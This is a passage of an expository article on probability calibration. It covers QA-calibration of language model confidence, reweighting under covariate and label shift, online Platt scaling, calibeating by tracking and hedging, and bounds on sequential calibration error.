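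The older definitions are still used alongside top-label calibration. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) lists the pooled and class-wise errors as the two in common use, and *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls the pooled version the "most natural extension" of binary calibration. Rescaling also persists, as in the version of histogram binning in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025). But the *Theoretical Description* in the documentation for MAPIE, a software library for estimating uncertainty, gives Gupta and Ramdas's definition of top-label calibration.

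### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can give a confidence score with its answer, but open questions have no fixed list of classes by which to group the answers. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri, Ramdas and colleagues (2024) group similar questions and answers together. If the possible answers form a short list and each answer is its own group, their definition of calibration becomes top-label calibration.

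In their example, which resembles the one with two patients, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. It is right 65% of the time on one subject and 95% on another, so its overall accuracy is 80% if it gets equal numbers of questions on each. The stated confidence is still too high for someone who asks only about the first subject.

To form the groups, they use a small language model to turn each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers, then repeatedly split the lists, keeping similar ones together. They apply histogram binning within each group. Small groups raise the same problem as the rare classes of CIFAR-100, so a second version adapts scaling-binning, the hybrid that fits a curve first. It fits a separate S-shaped curve to each group but pulls the curves for small groups towards the overall pattern.

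They tested these methods on five sets of questions with two models, Mistral and Gemma, and used a third model, Llama 3.1, to judge whether the answers were correct. The results below are for Mistral on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with one of the two prompts.

| Correction | Average error within groups |
|---|---|
| None | 0.639 |
| Histogram binning, all groups pooled | 0.352 |
| Platt scaling, all groups pooled | 0.258 |
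| Histogram binning within groups | 0.197 |
| Curve fitted by group, then binning within groups | 0.149 |

The results for Gemma were similar. The comparison favours the methods that split the data, because the error is defined using the same groups they use. Both models are also old, so the initial error of 0.639 is weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment suggests that a pooled correction can leave large errors within particular subjects.

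The distribution-free guarantee also holds for these groups and requires a similar amount of data. For a guaranteed error of 0.1, Manggala and colleagues recommend 300 to 500 cases per bin, depending on the size of the calibration set. The guarantee must also allow for errors in the labels if another model judges the answers, or for errors in the fitted curve if the bins use its values. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a calibration guarantee for a form of histogram binning that uses unreliable labels.

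### What a calibrated confidence leaves open

If a confidence of 60% in disease D is top-label calibrated, then 60% of the patients who receive this report have D. A patient learns nothing about which disease she has if it is not D. She also cannot assume that the 60% holds for people like her, because D might be present in 80% of the men who receive the report and 40% of the women.

In their paper's ethics statement, Gupta and Ramdas warn that a well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily accurate or fair, and may often be wrong in medicine, criminal law or banking. For example, a model that gives every diagnosis a confidence of 55% is perfectly calibrated if 45% of its diagnoses are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* adds that people who know a model is calibrated may trust it too much and overlook its errors.

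According to the ethics statement, the calibration data must also be fresh and representative. If the calibration set is too small, the guarantee may be too weak to be meaningful in practice. If the cases change significantly after calibration, the classifier may need further correction.

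## 2021 to 2023: calibration when the data change over time

The guarantees described so far no longer hold if the data change after calibration, as when a bank's customers go from a boom into a recession. Ramdas and his colleagues studied two remedies. The bank can reweight its old data if it knows what kind of change has happened, or otherwise keep correcting its forecasts as new outcomes arrive.

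### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but cases with the same features keep the same chance of the event. A bank might attract younger applicants, for example, while the risk at each age stays the same. Gupta and colleagues correct for this by giving each calibration case a weight: the frequency of its features in the new data divided by their frequency in the old. Each bin then reports

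(sum of weight × label) / (sum of weights).

Suppose young people make up 20% of the calibration cases, both overall and in a particular bin. In that bin, 40% of the young people and 20% of the older people defaulted, so the ordinary frequency of default is 24%. If young people make up half of the new applicants, each young person gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each older person gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted frequency is then 30%.

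If the bank knows the weights exactly and they lie between L and U, it keeps a distribution-free guarantee, but the error bound includes a factor of (U/L)², which is 16 here because U/L = 4. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration cases, so offsetting that factor takes 256 times as many cases. In practice the bank must also estimate the weights from unlabelled new cases. The guarantee then holds only as the data grow without limit, and only if the estimates approach the true weights for every possible set of features.

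Label shift requires less knowledge. Here the classes become more or less common, but the cases within each class look the same as before. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct for this with one weight per class, the class's new share divided by its old share. In one of their examples, class 1 grows from 50% of cases to 80%, so its weight is 1.6 and the weight of class 0 is 0.4. A bin that used to contain 50% class 1 should now report

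(0.5 × 1.6) / (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8.

Estimating the new class shares requires no new labels. Suppose that, on the old data, the classifier predicts class 1 for 90% of class 1 cases and 20% of class 0 cases. If it predicts class 1 for 76% of the new cases, the new share q of class 1 must satisfy 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.76, so q = 0.8.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the error in each bin is at most 2κ times the original error, plus a term for mistakes in the weights, where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. In the example κ = 4, so the original error could grow eightfold. They also tested the method on white wine ratings, raising the share of good wines from 20% in the calibration data to 50% in the test data. In the four random splits they plotted, the reweighted forecasts stayed close to the observed frequencies, while the uncorrected ones did not.

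Both methods assume that something about the data has stayed the same. Neither covers a recession in which a kind of borrower who used to repay starts defaulting, because borrowers with the same features then have a different risk of default, and the defaulters have different features from earlier ones.

### Updating the curve after every case

Online Platt scaling makes no assumption about the kind of change, but it needs new labels. After each forecast, the bank learns the outcome and adjusts the two parameters of the Platt curve before making the next forecast. Gupta and Ramdas replace the score s in Platt's formula with logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)) and start with a = 1 and b = 0, so the curve initially leaves the score unchanged.

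Each update is meant to reduce the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. Fitting a and b to minimize this loss is logistic regression with a single input, logit(s), so Gupta and Ramdas could use existing algorithms for online logistic regression. They chose the online Newton step, which is fast here because it updates only two parameters.

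These algorithms have bounded regret. Regret is the total loss of the online forecasts minus the total loss of the best single curve, chosen after seeing all the data. The bound holds for any sequence of cases and grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. For scores between 0.01 and 0.99 and curves with a² + b² ≤ 4, the regret of the online Newton step is at most about 506 after 10,000 forecasts and 758 after a million, which is about 0.05 and less than 0.001 per forecast. For comparison, always forecasting 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per case.

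A forecaster with low regret can still be badly calibrated, because the best single curve it is compared with may be badly calibrated, even on data that do not change. One curve for the whole period may also be a poor standard if the right correction varies over time. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that algorithms with low regret on recent data might do better.

Gupta and Ramdas used a simulation to show what online Platt scaling can and cannot correct with its two parameters. The true probability alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 each time the input crosses a multiple of 5, and the typical input drifts from 0 to 24 over 6,000 cases. They trained a classifier on the first 1,000. Between cases 3,500 and 4,000, no Platt curve could correct the classifier's errors, and the online method made less confident forecasts, between 0.2 and 0.4. By the last 500 cases, the classifier was predicting the opposite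 of what happened, and the online method became accurate again by reversing its predictions.

Gupta and Ramdas knew of no earlier online version of post-hoc calibration, but Nikolaou, Mellor and colleagues (2020) had described one in *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning*, under the name "Online Platt Scaling". They applied it to boosting, which combines many simple classifiers. They used each batch of 50 or 100 cases to update either the classifier or the calibration curve, and a separate algorithm learned which use helped more. On Spambase, a dataset of emails, this reduced the log-loss from 2.37 to 0.48. A fixed schedule reduced it to 0.53, so most of the gain came from calibration rather than from learning the schedule. Gupta and Ramdas added the regret bound and a further step that corrects the curve's errors.

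### Calibeating: tracking and hedging

That further step is calibeating, a term coined by Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart. It uses an existing forecaster only to sort cases into groups, then makes new forecasts from the past outcomes in each group. Gupta and Ramdas group the online Platt forecasts into bins of width ε, usually 0.1.

In the variant called tracking, the new forecast is the past frequency of the event in the bin. If the event followed 85% of the earlier forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, the next forecast in that range becomes 0.85. Gupta and Ramdas prove that tracking costs little sharpness, which they measure by squaring the observed frequency in each forecast's bin and averaging over all forecasts. The loss is at most

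ε + ε²/4 + (log T + 1)/(εT),

or about 0.11 for ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000. That is a weak promise. If the event happens half the time, the whole scale runs only from 0.25 to 0.5.

Tracking has no calibration guarantee against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The adversary can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. The same strategy works against any forecaster whose next forecast is predictable.

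The other variant, hedging, escapes by randomizing. The adversary may know the probabilities of the possible forecasts but not which one the forecaster will draw. Within each bin of Platt forecasts, Gupta and Ramdas run a separate copy of an algorithm that Foster published in 1999. With ε = 0.1, it chooses among the values 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95:

1. For each value, compute how often the event happened when the algorithm forecast it.
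2. If some value's frequency is within 0.05 of the value, forecast that value.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbours where the lower value's frequency is too high and the upper value's is too low. Such a pair always exists.
4. Choose between them at random, favouring the one with the smaller error.

Suppose it rained 45% of the time when the forecast was 0.35, and 38% of the time when it was 0.45. A dry hour improves calibration if the forecast is 0.35 and worsens it if the forecast is 0.45, and a wet hour does the opposite. The adversary has to choose the weather without knowing which of the two forecasts will be made.

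This is the algorithm that ended up forecasting a 0.35 chance of rain for every hour in Pittsburgh. Running a separate copy in each bin preserves the Platt forecasts' distinctions between cases.

Hedging has a calibration guarantee for every possible sequence of outcomes. Its expected calibration error, measured on the forecasts actually made, is at most

ε/2 + 2·sqrt(1/(ε²T)).

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 after a million. Wider bins help when data are scarce. With ε = 0.2, the bound after 10,000 forecasts is 0.20. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use until a forecaster has made hundreds of thousands of forecasts. It also limits only the average error, so a rarely used forecast can be far off.

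Volodymyr Kuleshov and Stefano Ermon proposed binning and hedging on top of an existing forecaster in 2017, before the term "calibeating" existed. Gupta and Ramdas write that the main idea "can equally be credited" to Kuleshov and Ermon, and the two papers have the same calibration bound. Kuleshov and Ermon allowed any underlying forecaster, whereas Gupta and Ramdas build a specific one that adapts over time. They also prove a tighter limit on how much hedging can reduce accuracy.

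### Tests on drifting and shuffled data

Gupta and Ramdas tested these methods on four public datasets on bank marketing, credit card default, customers leaving a bank, and fetal health. To create drift, they sorted each dataset roughly by one feature, such as age. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the first 1,000 cases (626 for fetal health) and treated the rest as a stream. They repeated the experiment 100 times, then did the same with shuffled data.

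The comparison included the uncorrected forest, a Platt curve fitted once, and a Platt curve refitted to all past data every 500 cases (every 100 for fetal health). On the drifting data, online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than these three, and both forms of calibeating usually reduced it further. Tracking did best on every dataset, generally by a clear margin, and also on the shuffled data, where the other methods were closer together. Calibeating reduced sharpness by only about 0.005, far less than the proven bound.

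So the method without a calibration guarantee was the best calibrated. This is consistent with the argument against tracking, which requires outcomes that respond to the forecast, because a customer's decision to leave a bank does not depend on a researcher's forecast. Hedging makes more sense where people can react to the forecasts, as fraudsters might when they probe a bank's filter.

Periodic refitting did almost as well as online Platt scaling on the real datasets, so a bank that already refits its curve regularly may gain little from updating after every case. Refitting did much worse in simulations with stronger drift. In one, the direction in which the inputs varied most rotated by 180 degrees, and in another the share of positive cases rose from 50% to 90%. One likely reason is that each refit gives old cases as much weight as new ones.

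Tracking has a similar weakness. Suppose a bin has 900 past cases, 85% of them positive, and the true frequency of positives suddenly drops to 50%. After another 100 cases, tracking still predicts about 81.5%, unless the updated Platt curve has moved the new cases to a different bin.

The drift in the four datasets was also artificial. Sorting customers by age changes the mix of customers over time, but it does not imitate a recession or a change in behaviour. The results held, however, when Gupta and Ramdas changed the bin width to 0.05 or 0.2, and replacing Platt scaling with beta calibration improved them in most cases.

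All the online methods need true labels to keep arriving. A rain forecaster learns the outcome within hours, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a loan is repaid, and the correction is delayed by as long. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it refuses everyone above some level of risk, the bins above that level stop receiving labels, and their forecasts can go out of date without anyone noticing. Reweighting avoids the wait for labels, but it requires assuming a particular kind of shift.

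### Announcing an interval instead of randomizing

Randomized forecasts are awkward to use because two identical applicants could receive risks of 0.35 and 0.45 from a random draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, remove the randomness by letting the forecaster announce either one value or a narrow interval between two neighbouring values. An interval is always scored at the endpoint nearer the outcome, so a forecast of 0.35 to 0.45 for rain counts as 0.45 if it rains and 0.35 if it stays dry.

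Their algorithm differs from Foster's only in announcing both neighbouring values instead of choosing one at random. In the rain example, the record of 0.35 had too many wet hours and the record of 0.45 had too few. A dry hour goes to 0.35 and a wet hour to 0.45, so either outcome improves the record it joins. As a result, no value's total error ever exceeds its tolerance by more than one case. With m values, the average error after T forecasts exceeds the tolerance by at most m/T. For m = 10 the tolerance is 0.05, and after 10,000 forecasts the excess is at most 0.001.

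Randomized single forecasts cannot match this, because Gupta and Ramdas prove that an adversary can always keep the expected excess of such forecasts at the order of 1/sqrt(T). Cutting the excess to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many forecasts, compared with ten times as many for the interval forecaster.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on the scoring rule. Without a limit on width, a forecaster could always forecast "0 to 1" and have no error. Gupta and Ramdas reply that a narrow interval is almost as useful to a layperson as a single number. They compare giving an interval to buying and selling the same bet at slightly different prices.

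A bigger problem than the width is that the score does not measure how often it rains after the forecaster announces a given interval. Suppose she announces "0.35 to 0.45" twice for every three times she announces "0.45" alone, and it always rains after the interval and never after the single number. The score counts all five announcements as 0.45, and it rains after 40% of them, which is within the tolerance. But a listener who took the interval to mean a chance of about 40% saw rain every time. An adversary can keep this pattern going indefinitely against the algorithm.

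Gupta and Ramdas compare their intervals to Venn predictors, the family that includes Venn-Abers. The earlier doubt about whether a user can tell from such a pair of numbers what to report also applies here. The theorem shows how much a small change in the rules can achieve, but it does not justify reading the announced intervals as frequencies.

### How fast the error can shrink

The 2022 result allows a fixed tolerance. Without one, the forecaster has to use a finer grid of values as T grows. Theorists usually state the rates for the cumulative error, which is T times the average error. With m grid values, rounding contributes about T/m to the cumulative error and chance contributes about sqrt(mT). The two are about equal when m is about T^(1/3), which gives a cumulative error of order T^(2/3). Foster and Rakesh Vohra achieved this rate in 1998, and nobody improved on it for more than two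 decades. The hedging bound above is weaker, with a cumulative error of order T^(3/4) even for the best choice of ε, because every bin needs its own copy of the algorithm.

*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) made progress by introducing a simplified game. The board is a row of cells, each representing a range of probabilities. One player picks an empty cell, and the other marks it plus or minus to show the direction of the forecaster's past error in that range. A new mark can erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, just as later forecasts can cancel earlier errors. The remaining marks represent errors the forecaster cannot undo. The game led to a proof that an adversary can force a cumulative error of order T^0.528, more than the sqrt(T) that fair coin flips produce by chance.

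*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) let players reuse erased cells and proved that some forecaster does better than T^(2/3), by an unspecified amount. It also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389. The proof gave no practical way to compute the forecasts. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) gave an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as T^3.5. This is efficient in theory, but 10,000 forecasts would take something like 10^15 operations.

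In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit improvement on T^(2/3), an error of order T^0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Constants aside, this is about 5% less than T^(2/3) after a million forecasts, so it makes little difference to forecasters today. The best possible exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663.
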